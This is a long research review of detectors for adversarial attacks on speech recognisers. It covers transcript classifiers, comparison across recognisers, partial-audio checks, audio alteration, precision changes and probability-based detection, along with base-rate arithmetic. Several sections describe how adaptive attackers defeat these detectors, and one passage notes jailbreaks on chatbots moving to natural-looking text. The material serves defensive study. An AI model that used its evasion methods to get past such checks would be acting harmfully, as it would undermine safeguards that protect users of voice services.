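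Memorising the target phrase is a risk with text classifiers, but it couldn't have helped the detector in *Trust but Verify*, which turned the transcript back into speech with a text-to-speech program and compared the sound with the original recording. Ordinary recognition errors did affect this detector, because some clean recordings also matched poorly when DeepSpeech had misheard them.

#### Testing on new attacks

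A detector also needs testing on attacks absent from its training, as an early audio detector shows. In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on features of the sound. They used two datasets, one containing Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on DeepSpeech and the other a black-box attack on a program that recognises single spoken commands. Half of the recordings in each dataset were unattacked, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

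| Attack used in training | Accuracy on the white-box attack | Accuracy on the black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Black-box | 48.8% | 98.4% |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

The detector trained on the black-box attack did no better than guessing on the white-box attack. The two datasets also used different recordings and attacked different programs, so the change of attack may not explain the whole drop in performance. A detector trained on both attacks worked on both, but that doesn't show how it would do on a third.

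A text classifier could reach nearly 100% accuracy on the white-box data by memorising the target phrases, because the 900 attacks used only three, among them "Open all doors". In the black-box dataset, however, each of ten command words was the target of 180 attacks and also appeared in 180 unattacked recordings. If every attack succeeded and the program recognised every clean command, each word would appear equally often in the attacked and clean transcripts. The total variation distance between them would then be zero, and no text classifier could beat 50% accuracy.

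Samizade and colleagues also trained their detector on two of the white-box phrases and tested it on the third. Its accuracy stayed above 99%, because the perturbation leaves similar traces in the sound whatever the phrase. A word-count classifier trained only on "Open all doors" and a command to switch off the wifi would probably not flag the third phrase, a request for a table at a seafood restaurant.

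#### Reporting a low false positive rate

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a logistic regression on WavLM's internal data to distinguish attacks from ordinary noise, keeping all versions of a recording on the same side of the train-test split. For the attack in the table above, at a hundredth of the speech's energy, the detector's AUC was 0.97. But at the threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, it also flagged 20% of the noisy recordings.

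Researchers should fix a low false positive rate in advance, such as 0.1%, and report how many attacks the detector catches at that rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean transcripts without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

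### How many alarms would be real

Such low rates matter because attacks are presumably rare. If a share π of utterances is attacked, and the detector has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With one attack in 10,000 utterances, as on the service imagined earlier, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% is right in only about 0.9% of its alarms. Catching every attack would raise this share to just 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

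| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 utterances | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

Hallucinations alone could make most of a detector's alarms false. If 1% of clean transcripts contain a hallucination and the detector flags half of these, it raises 50 false alarms per 10,000 clean utterances. If one utterance in 10,000 is an attack, fewer than 2% of the detector's alarms would be real, even if it made no other mistakes.

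The figure of one attack in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true frequency on most services is unknown. Attacks can be much more common among transcripts that are already under suspicion. If investigators expect one in 20 disputed money transfers to involve an attack, about 83% of the alarms from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct, assuming its error rates are the same for those transcripts.

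### Uses for an unreliable alarm

A detector whose alarms are mostly false shouldn't be used to block customers or accuse anyone of an attack. It can still help investigators decide which transcripts to read first. In the example with one attack in 10,000 transcripts, a flagged transcript is about 90 times as likely to come from an attack as a randomly chosen one. Reading 101 flagged transcripts would turn up 0.9 attacks on average, compared with 0.01 in 101 random ones.

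An alarm can also trigger a check that would take too much time or computation to run on every utterance. Ranjan and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer, and Waldendorf and colleagues suggest rerouting problematic inputs or saving them for later analysis. A service that kept the audio could transcribe it again with another recogniser.

The simplest response is to ask the speaker to repeat or confirm the request. A false alarm then delays the speaker by a few seconds, and asking is often useful anyway because the transcript may contain an ordinary error. A service could reasonably ask more often before a money transfer or another action that is hard to undo. But people whose speech the recogniser handles badly would have to answer more often, so the company should check how often each group of speakers has to repeat itself. For some speakers, typing or pressing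 a button would be a better way to confirm than repeating the words.

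## What detectors gain from a second transcript or the recogniser's probabilities

A service that keeps the recording can check a transcript without involving the speaker by transcribing the audio again in a different way. Suppose a resident says "what's the weather like" and an attack makes the main recogniser write "unlock the door". A second recogniser will probably still write something about the weather. Both transcripts are good English, so only the disagreement between them reveals the attack. Researchers have the correct text to compare against, but a deployed detector doesn't, so it uses the second transcript instead, even though that transcript has errors of its own.

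A second transcript or the recogniser's probabilities can raise the limit on what a detector can achieve. With one transcript per recording, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of attacked and clean transcripts can be zero, for example when an attacker issues each command as often as the owner does. Even then, if two recognisers disagree on 90% of attacked recordings and 2% of clean ones, flagging every disagreement gives those percentages as the true and false positive rates, so the TV between attacked and clean pairs of transcripts is at least 0.88. A second transcript can never lower TV, because a detector can ignore it.

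How much it helps depends on the attack failing in the second reading while clean speech comes out much the same both times.

### Comparing different recognisers

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrows a method from airliner software, in which independently written programs do the same job and a disagreement reveals a fault. Its detector, MVP-EARS, protected an early version of DeepSpeech by comparing its transcripts with those from Google Cloud Speech, Amazon Transcribe and a slightly newer version of DeepSpeech. In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't", and the attack made the protected version output "A sight for sore eyes". Google and Amazon transcribed the sentence correctly, and the newer DeepSpeech output "I wish you live".

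MVP-EARS converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds count as a match. It then gives each pair of transcripts a similarity score between 0 and 1. With three extra recognisers, each recording yields three scores, which a support vector machine uses to label the recording clean or attacked. This classifier is as simple as those in single-transcript detectors, but its features are far more informative.

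With three extra recognisers, the detector was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 attacked and 2,400 clean recordings, with a true positive rate of 99.79% and a false positive rate of 0.04%. With only one extra recogniser, it was nearly as good, with accuracies between 98.9% and 99.7%. If one utterance in 10,000 is an attack, about a fifth of the three-recogniser detector's alarms would be real. But the 0.04% rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could easily be 0.2%, and then only about 5% of alarms would be real.

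The clean recordings were audiobooks. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues added random noise with about four times the power of the speech and treated the results as untargeted attacks. The detector flagged more than 90% of them, at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean audio. Nobody had optimised that noise against a recogniser, so the result suggests that the detector would flag most ordinary speech in such noise. An inaccurate second recogniser causes a similar problem. When the only extra recogniser was Kaldi, which made many mistakes on the clean recordings, the detector's accuracy fell below 80%.

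The method can also miss attacks whose target resembles the spoken sentence, such as "turn the heating on" becoming "turn the heating off". An attack that produces the same command on every recogniser would evade it. No such attack was available in 2018, so Zeng and colleagues simulated some by replacing low similarity scores with high ones. A detector trained on ordinary attacks caught between 30% and 65% of simulated attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers. Training on simulated attacks raised accuracy to 97.2%, but the false positive rate rose to 3.5%.

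The untargeted attacks of 2026 cause errors in several recognisers at once, but not necessarily the same errors. Under T-SemAttack, VibeVoice-ASR and Qwen3-ASR turned the same sentence into two unrelated texts, so comparing the transcripts would still have shown that something was wrong.

In *Adversarial Command Detection Using Parallel Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Sankar and colleagues (2021) reasoned that the second recogniser can be lightweight because its transcript only has to be good enough for a comparison. Their main recogniser was a version of Kaldi. Of the four lighter recognisers they paired with it, Pocketsphinx, which runs on a credit-card-sized computer called a Raspberry Pi, worked best. Pocketsphinx had a word error rate of 63% on clean commands, compared with 40% for the main recogniser, but using the word error rate between the two transcripts to detect attacks still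 gave an AUC of 0.898. At one threshold, the detector caught half of the attacks and flagged no clean commands.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a service could catch half of all attacks without disturbing normal use. Their test had only 20 clean commands, too few to establish this, since a detector with a 14% false positive rate would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them. The attacked commands were also hidden in music, while the clean ones were plain synthetic speech. Some of the disagreement may be due to the music, so the detector might flag a customer who talks while the radio is on.

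They also suggest retraining the small recogniser often, so that an attacker can't obtain a current copy to practise on. Halving the training data of one partner shortened its training by 22%, but its AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.773.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

A detector can get a second transcript from the same recogniser by giving it only part of the recording. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, transcribed the first half by itself and compared the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For clean speech, the two should nearly match. A targeted attack fits its perturbation to the whole recording, so cutting off the end tends to spoil the attack.

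In one clean example, the full transcript starts "then good bye said the rats", and the first half of the recording alone gives "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six differs. An attacked recording gives "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half gives "he goes cancer". None of those three words matches the first three of the full transcript, so the word error rate is 100%. The command is fluent, but that does not affect this test.

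The AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on audiobooks. It rose to 0.969 when Yang and colleagues transcribed the first four fifths of the recording and compared letters instead of words. The AUC of a small neural network trained directly on the same recordings was only 0.712 and 0.645.

The method, known as temporal dependency, does worse on untargeted attacks. In tests on seven recognisers for four languages, *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) reports an average AUC of 0.95 against Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack but 0.78 against Kenansville, an untargeted attack that discards the weakest components of a recording. This is probably because Kenansville damages each stretch of speech separately, so the recogniser mistranscribes the first half in much the same way with or without the second half. The average AUC was only 0.55, barely better than guessing, against another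 untargeted attack, which changes fewer words.

An attacker can also design the perturbation to survive the cut. Yang and colleagues tried this themselves by adding a second loss to the attack's objective:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (ℓ(whole recording, t) + ℓ(first part, beginning of t))

When the attacker knew that the detector would cut the recording in half, the AUC fell to 0.607. It recovered to 0.889 when the detector cut at a random point instead. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that random cuts make the method robust, but the attack was designed for only one cut. When the attack was designed for cuts at a half, two thirds and three quarters, the AUC against random cuts was 0.785. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a later attack that was also designed for several cuts and fooled the detector every time, with little added noise.

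*Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (Liu and Ditzler, December 2020) presents an attack that works without knowing where the recording will be cut. DeepSpeech reads a recording in both directions and carries a memory from frame to frame. The attack penalises the influence of this memory and rewards the influence of the current frame, so that each stretch of audio produces its part of the target phrase by itself. DeepSpeech transcribed half of one recording as "helo google please cancel m" under this attack, but as "strage inlee" under Carlini and Wagner's.

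The detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.662, but the average perturbation was about 15 decibels louder, and 21% of the words in the full transcripts differed from the target, compared with 13% for the older attack. One full transcript ended in "adversarial exampl", so evading the comparison can leave a spelling mistake that a transcript-only detector could find.

### Changing the audio slightly

WaveGuard keeps the whole recording but alters it before the second transcription. It flags a recording if the number of letter changes between the two transcripts, divided by the length of the longer one, exceeds a threshold. Hussain and colleagues tested five alterations:

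- lowering the sampling rate and raising it again
- rounding each sample to 6 bits
- weakening very high and very low frequencies
- converting the sound to a mel spectrogram, which keeps roughly what human hearing uses, and rebuilding the audio from it
- linear predictive coding, which rebuilds the speech from a model of the vocal tract.

In one example, an attack makes DeepSpeech write "browse to evil dot com". After the audio is rounded to 6 bits, the transcript is the original sentence, "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", with two letters missing. Against three targeted attacks, with about 100 recordings per attack, the detection AUC was at least 0.99 in every case but one, where it was 0.93.

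An untargeted attack that applied the same perturbation to every recording was harder for WaveGuard to detect, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.97. But one of the resulting transcripts reads "there ae little ied ne callyuack", which a spell-checker would flag. Where the audio is available, it would make sense to combine WaveGuard, which works best when the attacker imposes a completely different sentence, with a transcript-only detector, which works best when the attack produces garbled text.

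Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector by optimising a perturbation to produce the target phrase both before and after the alteration. This defeated the three simplest alterations with perturbations 33 to 44 decibels quieter than the speech. The AUC for rounding fell to 0.11, far below guessing, because rounding now changed the attacked transcripts less than the clean ones. Defeating the mel spectrogram and linear predictive coding took a clearly audible perturbation, only 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech.

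Adding random noise is an even simpler alteration. In the 2025 student poster mentioned earlier, Parveez used noise to detect three attacks on the base English version of Whisper and on Wav2Vec2, with an AUC of at least 0.993 in all six combinations. A second test, noise flooding, measures the smallest amount of noise that changes the transcript. Attacked recordings usually need less. The AUCs for this test ranged from 0.899 to 0.990.

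These are excellent results for a test that takes so little computation, but the clean recordings were 113 audiobook clips. A recording from a busy street may already be so noisy that a little more noise changes the transcript. The poster also reports no attack designed to withstand the noise, although Carlini and Wagner had already built one in 2018.

### Changing the numerical precision

A detector can also change how the recogniser calculates instead of changing the audio. A neural network's numbers can be stored in 32 bits or, to save time and memory, in either of two common 16-bit formats, and each format rounds slightly differently. These differences hardly ever change the transcript of clean audio, but they often stop a finely tuned perturbation from working. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, from March 2026, describes a detector that transcribes each recording in all three formats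 and averages the word error rates across the three pairs of transcripts.

Suppose two formats give "unlock the door" and one gives "unlock the store". The three pairs have error rates of 0, 1/3 and 1/3, so the score, their average, is about 0.22. Clean speech nearly always scores 0, so even a small difference between transcripts can indicate an attack. This matters because many attacks partly survive a change of format. When researchers attacked Whisper in the 32-bit format, 28% of the recordings still produced the exact target in one 16-bit format and 39% in the other.

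The detector needs no attacked examples for training because it fits a bell curve to the scores of clean recordings and flags scores that are improbable under that curve. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 for two types of recogniser, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper and another transformer.

An attacker who optimises the perturbation for all three formats at once defeats the method. In tests on German speech, the AUC fell to about 0.48, and the perturbation became only 1 to 2 decibels louder relative to the speech.

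### Using the recogniser's probabilities

A recogniser computes probabilities for every possible symbol before it outputs a text. These probabilities can reveal uncertainty even when the resulting sentence is fluent. DistriBlock, a detector by Pizarro and colleagues, uses the probabilities without a second transcription.

At each step of the transcription, it computes six numbers. Three are the highest, lowest and median probability given to any symbol. Another is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

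H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

With only three symbols, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.90. The last two numbers measure how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. Speech sounds usually last for several steps, so sudden changes may be a sign of tampering. DistriBlock takes the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each number over the whole recording, which gives 24 scores.

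The simplest detector uses one score, the median probability at each step averaged over all steps. When the recogniser is confident, nearly all symbols have a tiny probability, so the median is tiny too. As with PVP, the detector learns the score's normal range from clean recordings alone. Pizarro and colleagues also trained a small neural network on all the characteristics, using 80 attacked and 80 clean recordings.

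Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the single score's average AUC fell only from 99% when the clean recordings were quiet to 97% when they contained background noise or echo, even though noise raised one recogniser's word error rate from 3% to 12%. The neural network also detected attacks that hide the perturbation below the threshold of human hearing, with an average AUC of 99%, although it was not trained on any.

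Untargeted attacks were harder to detect. The single score had an average AUC of 0.90 against Kenansville and 0.60 against the attack that changes fewer words. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate below 1%, but they also required the detector to catch at least half of the attacks. This requirement raised the single score's average false positive rate to 49% across three untargeted attacks. The neural network's average was 15%, which is still far too high for everyday use.

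An attacker who knows about DistriBlock can add a penalty that pulls the scores towards their normal values. Such attacks reduced the detectors' accuracy to between 45% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. They also needed much louder noise. The noise in ordinary attacks was on average 31 to 54 decibels quieter than the speech, depending on the recogniser, but in these attacks it was only 5 to 18 decibels quieter.

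Pizarro and colleagues used that noise to detect attacks. They filtered the recordings, transcribed them again and compared the two transcripts, which correctly classified between 88% and 97% of recordings. An attacker could try to account for the filter, as Hussain and colleagues did for WaveGuard's alterations.

*Precision-Varying Prediction* tests a combined detector that measures entropy in all three number formats. Attackers could still reduce its AUC to about 0.5, but on one recogniser the noise had to be slightly stronger than the speech. The need for such loud noise protects a smart speaker in an occupied room better than a service that transcribes uploaded files, which nobody may ever listen to.

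### Access, cost and known weaknesses

The PVP researchers also ran four detectors on the same 200 attacked and 200 clean audiobook recordings. The table gives the range of AUCs across three versions of each recogniser.

| Recogniser | Temporal dependency | Noise flooding | PVP | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Older encoder–decoder | 0.81–0.83 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
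| Transformer | 0.85–0.91 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.91–0.96 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.94–0.99 |

On Whisper, the temporal dependency test from 2018 beat PVP. But the 2018 test failed on utterances of one or two words, so the researchers had to leave them out. Many voice commands are that short. PVP took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding. DistriBlock did best overall, but it needs the recogniser's full probabilities, which closed commercial services don't usually provide.

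The next table adds the other methods and a detector that sees only one transcript. The best results come from different attacks and recordings, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Best reported result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | Text only | Very little | No published test on attacks | Can't detect a command that users also say |
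| Several recognisers (Zeng and colleagues) | Audio and other recognisers | One to three more transcriptions | 99.88% accuracy | Targets close to the spoken words; very noisy speech |
| Small second recogniser (Cheng and colleagues) | Audio and another recogniser | One cheap transcription | AUC 0.898 | Only 20 clean commands tested |
| Temporal dependency (Yang and colleagues) | Audio and the recogniser | Transcribing part of the audio again | AUC 0.99, in tests by Pizarro and colleagues | Very short commands; attacks that survive the cut |
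| WaveGuard (Hussain and colleagues) | Audio and the recogniser | One more transcription, plus up to 0.8 seconds | AUC 1.00 on targeted attacks | Attacks that survive the alteration, though some are audible |
| Noise adding (Parveez) | Audio and the recogniser | At least one more transcription | AUC 1.00 | No reported test on noisy speech or adaptive attacks |
| *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* | Audio and control of the recogniser's number format | Two more transcriptions | AUC 0.99 | Weaker on Whisper; attacks optimised for all formats |
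| DistriBlock (Pizarro and colleagues) | The recogniser's probabilities | About 0.02 seconds | Average AUC 0.99 | Untargeted attacks; adaptive attacks, though noisy |

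## Attackers who know that the transcript is checked

To get past a detector that examines the audio, an attacker often has to make the perturbation louder. To get past a transcript-only detector, choosing a different sentence may be enough. The argument has four steps:

1. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the text.
2. Some text that serves the attacker's purpose also looks like an ordinary clean transcript.
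3. The detector sees only the text.
4. The attacker can therefore choose a text that will pass before touching the audio.

An attack gets through if even one text serves the attacker's purpose, can be produced by the recogniser under attack, and is cleared by the detector. A detector could flag 99% of the texts that meet the first two conditions and still fail, because the attacker needs only one of the rest. The defender can make the detector clear fewer texts, but the total variation bound limits how far that helps before the detector flags clean transcripts too.

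This kind of detector uses only the transcript. Whether an attacker can evade it depends on how many different transcripts the attacker can make the recognizer produce, whether any of them both serves the attacker's purpose and looks ordinary, and whether the attacker can tell which ones the detector will accept.

### Which sentences an attacker can produce

In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) attacked an English and a German version of DeepSpeech. They used Carlini and Wagner's method on 40 recording-target pairs per test, then adjusted the perturbations to make them inaudible.

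| Target, compared with the original sentence | English | English, noise hidden | German | German, noise hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different text of about the same length | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half as long | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% longer | 97.5% | 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| One negation word added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 40 cases per test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7% even after a perfect score. Still, the attacker clearly had many options. The negation result is an especially serious problem for text-based detection because a sentence with an added "not" usually reads as naturally as the original.

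One of the failed attacks tried to turn "Poor Alice" into "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm". The target has 39 characters and the original has ten. At one character per frame, plus a blank between the two o's in "door", DeepSpeech needs at least 40 frames for this target, or 0.8 seconds of audio. A two-word clip may barely be long enough. Markert and colleagues give a different explanation, that attacks become harder when the target contains many letters and sounds missing from the original. Either way, an attacker can often avoid the problem by choosing a shorter target or a longer recording.

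Length also seems to matter in the attacks on DeepSpeech by Dar and colleagues. They tried to turn one recording from each of 109 speakers into 16 different targets. The results include all 109 speakers for "open the door" and "call emergency services", but only 47 for a long sentence that starts "quantum driven flux engines jam". The paper doesn't explain the missing speakers, but those attacks probably failed. The results also include all 109 speakers for the nonsense phrase "do go big bag dig", so at that length it made little difference whether the target made sense.

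Attackers who can't tailor the perturbation to each recording have fewer target phrases to choose from. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) placed the same four-second sound before every utterance. On the most vulnerable of three recognisers, this produced "thank you" more than 99% of the time and "to be or not to be" about 70% of the time. When they added "that is the question" to the target, success fell to about 2%. The rarer words "carpe diem" worked slightly less often than "thank you". Such an attacker can mostly produce short, common phrases, which are also the hardest for a text classifier to flag.

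A language model in the recogniser can also help the attacker. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) used ordinary audiobook sentences as targets and measured how closely the transcripts matched them. Adding a language model raised the attack's success rate by 8 to 17 percentage points on all nine recognisers tested. When an attack almost works and the target is good English, the language model tends to correct the remaining mistakes.

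A text detector has its best chance against a targeted attack when the attack narrowly misses its target. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), only 35% of attacks produced the exact target, but most of the others were a few letters off. A spell-checker could catch some of those.

### Whether ordinary text is useful to the attacker

The text an attacker wants can be something that customers really say. If the recogniser controls a lock, "unlock the door" is enough. Someone who wants to falsify the record of a sales call could use "yes i agree to the new price".

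Other goals require less ordinary text. To steal money through a banking assistant, the attacker may need the transcript to include the name of an account that the customer has never paid. Rewording the request doesn't remove that name. A detector could flag new names, but it would also flag legitimate payments to new people.

An attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance may also not know what the conversation will be about when it plays. "Yes i agree to the new price" looks odd in reply to "what's your postcode?", but only a detector that also has the question can detect the mismatch. Short replies such as "yes" and "stop" largely avoid this mismatch.

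The attacker doesn't need access to the detector to guess that very common requests will pass, because a detector that flagged them would annoy too many users. For less common text, the attacker may have to experiment. If each candidate text has an independent chance q of passing, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 5% and 20 candidates, this is about 64%. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test all of them without anyone noticing. On the live service, the attacker would set off 19 alarms on average before the first success, so a company that investigates its alarms might notice the attempts.

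### What happens when attackers reword text

In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) tested rewording against small classifiers that detect phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trustworthy person or organisation. They trained ten classifiers on TF-IDF features from Korean phone calls, half of which were real scams. They then had large language models reword the scam transcripts while trying to preserve their meaning.

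Average accuracy fell from 97.66% to 81.35% with GPT-4o as the rewording model. The drop ranged from 2.9 percentage points for a random forest to 31 points for gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees. One rewording took about nine seconds and cost less than a cent.

The two averages aren't directly comparable. The first covers both scams and ordinary calls, but the second covers only scams, so it is a true positive rate. The reworded scams also seem to include calls whose original versions were in the training data, which may have made them easier to recognise.

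The rewording that best evaded the classifiers may not be the most useful to a scammer. In a smaller test, scripts reworded by the model Qwen2.5 lowered the classifiers' average accuracy by 34 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o, but they often drifted off topic or became incoherent. Li and colleagues measured similarity of meaning by comparing embeddings, but didn't test whether the reworded scripts would still deceive anyone.

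In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) compared logistic regression on TF-IDF features with DistilBERT, a compact language model. They tested both on 275 emails that other researchers had altered using four word- and character-level attacks.

| | TF-IDF and logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal emails | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on altered emails | 64.0% | 63.6% |
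| Altered phishing emails caught | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Altered legitimate emails passed | 30.4% | 24.1% |

DistilBERT's ability to use context did not make it more accurate overall than the other classifier. Both did only slightly better than flagging every email, which would have been right 59% of the time. Most of their errors were false alarms. The share of legitimate emails flagged rose from below 2% to at least 70%, while the share of phishing emails missed rose from about 1% to between 9% and 13%.

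The alterations may not explain all of this. The 275 emails came from a different source than the training data, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi don't report results for the unaltered versions of those emails. Also, nobody chose the alterations to fool these two classifiers in particular, and an attacker who did might evade them more often.

For attacked transcripts, the results are a warning that high accuracy on familiar text is little evidence of accuracy on new wording, even with a more capable model. The exact percentages don't carry over, because the two problems differ. A scammer has to keep enough of the story to persuade the victim, and a classifier can look for that story however it is worded. An attacked transcript such as "unlock the door" may contain no trace of the attack, so the attacker may not even need to reword it. But a scammer can freely add friendly small talk to a call, whereas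 extra words make an attack on a recogniser harder and may stop a voice command from working.

### Attackers who don't choose the words

Nafez and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker may want to keep speech out of a keyword search or an audit log. Any wrong transcript may do, but many look strange. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a recogniser turned a sentence about liking someone's account of himself into one that starts "and but martha and his wife's rather planted with himself". A text detector has a good chance of catching that.

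If the company then listens to the recording, the attack has failed. To avoid this, the attacker would have to make the output fluent as well as wrong. No published study seems to have measured how much harder this would be, but comparisons with targeted attacks give some idea. Olivier and colleagues built perturbations on public recognisers and tested them on twelve others. On four of these, the perturbations caused word error rates of 63% to 91%, but only 6% to 8% of the words matched the attacker's target sentences. On the other eight, the original sentence was completely lost, and 20% to 81% of the words matched the target.

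Producing any fluent sentence should be easier than producing a particular one, so these figures probably overstate the difficulty. A small change to the transcript may also be enough. In another experiment, Olivier and colleagues tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. This worked on average 18% of the time on recognisers that the attacker had not used to build the perturbation. Earlier research on a different recogniser had a success rate of 0% for whole target sentences. Adding "But" usually leaves a sentence fluent, but a keyword search would probably still find the sentence.

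The recogniser may also produce fluent text without any effort from the attacker. The attack on VibeVoice-ASR described earlier produced mostly readable English, although its objective did not include fluency. A text check therefore constrains an untargeted attacker most when the recogniser often outputs garble and someone follows up the alarms.

| What the attacker can do | Control over the text | What a text check might still catch |
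|---|---|---|
| Compute a perturbation for each recording with full access to the recogniser | Almost any text that fits the recording | Requests that must contain something unusual |
| Use one prepared perturbation for all recordings | Mostly short, common phrases | Phrases that don't fit the conversation, if the check sees it |
| Aim for a target without access to the recogniser's internals | Sometimes only approximate | Misspelt near misses |
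| Only make the transcript wrong | Little or none | Garbled or repetitive text |

### Testing a detector against an informed attacker

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. Only the threat model limits the attacker. It is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

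Research on detecting altered images showed the need for such tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge: unaware of the detector, aware of how it was built but lacking a copy, and fully informed. Two of the detectors were classifiers trained on attacked and normal images. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by an unaware attacker, but a fully informed attacker evaded them every time with only about 10% more distortion.

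An attacker unaware of the transcript detector would choose target texts without regard to it. One with partial knowledge would train a similar detector on different transcripts and choose targets that pass it. A fully informed attacker would choose targets using the real detector's scores. In all three cases, researchers should decide beforehand which texts would be useful to an attacker. Otherwise, an attack could count as successful even if its target text is harmless.

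The test should also measure the right thing. Suppose there are three useful commands, and the detector always flags two but never the third. If researchers choose commands at random, the detection rate is 67%. An informed attacker always chooses the third, so the detection rate is zero, provided that the attacker can produce that command from every recording. More generally,

adaptive detection rate = share of recordings for which the detector flags every useful text the attacker can produce

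Researchers should leave out recordings that cannot produce useful text, because the recogniser, not the detector, stopped those attacks. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but many voice services need a lower false positive rate.

A clear threat model also covers how much the attacker can learn from failed attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI programs that use websites, lets the attacker query the defended program for up to ten rounds in one test and not at all in another. The threat model should also include the attacker's goal, because some attackers may want false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes attacks meant to make people distrust a text detector. An attacker could try the same on a transcript detector by flooding it with strange but harmless speech.

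Researchers often miss attacks that work, even when they test their defences against attackers who know about them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such adaptive tests. They conclude that nobody can automate these tests, because each attack needs tailoring to the defence. Passing one adaptive test therefore doesn't prove that a transcript detector is safe, though failing against a short list of ordinary commands is enough to show that it is unsafe.

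### Secrecy, retraining and other replies

Keeping the detector secret had little effect in the image experiments. When Carlini and Wagner built their attack on a copy of the detector trained on separate data, 98% of attacks still succeeded, with 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed on an undefended system. Secrecy should help even less when the attacker wants a common command that any usable detector must accept. It is more useful for borderline texts, especially if the company limits the number of attempts.

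Adding randomness was the most effective defence in those experiments. On colour photographs, it forced attackers to use about five times as much distortion. But that detector checked whether small random changes to the network altered its decision about an image. Randomly varying a text classifier's threshold would make borderline texts riskier for the attacker without making "unlock the door" any more suspicious.

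Regular retraining would help against attackers who keep using the same odd phrases, but they can switch to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that training on a fixed set of attacks quickly fails against adaptive attackers. It notes that training gave image classifiers meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the current model. Even this kind of training can't help a detector that sees only the transcript distinguish an attack from ordinary speech when both produce the same text.

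Attacks on chatbots have already shifted toward natural-looking text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts older attacks that add unreadable strings to a request with newer ones that use another language model to write ordinary conversation. Filters for strange text do little to stop the newer attacks.

Combining the text check with an audio check is more promising, because the attacker has to evade both with the same recording. Attackers who evaded DistriBlock needed much louder noise, and Liu and Ditzler's attack on the temporal dependency test sometimes left spelling mistakes in the transcript. *Attack as Defense* (2021) similarly suggests adding a second image detector for the large distortions needed to evade the first. However, two checks that each flag 1% of clean recordings could together flag up to 2%. And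 if the target is an ordinary command, only the audio check can detect the attack.

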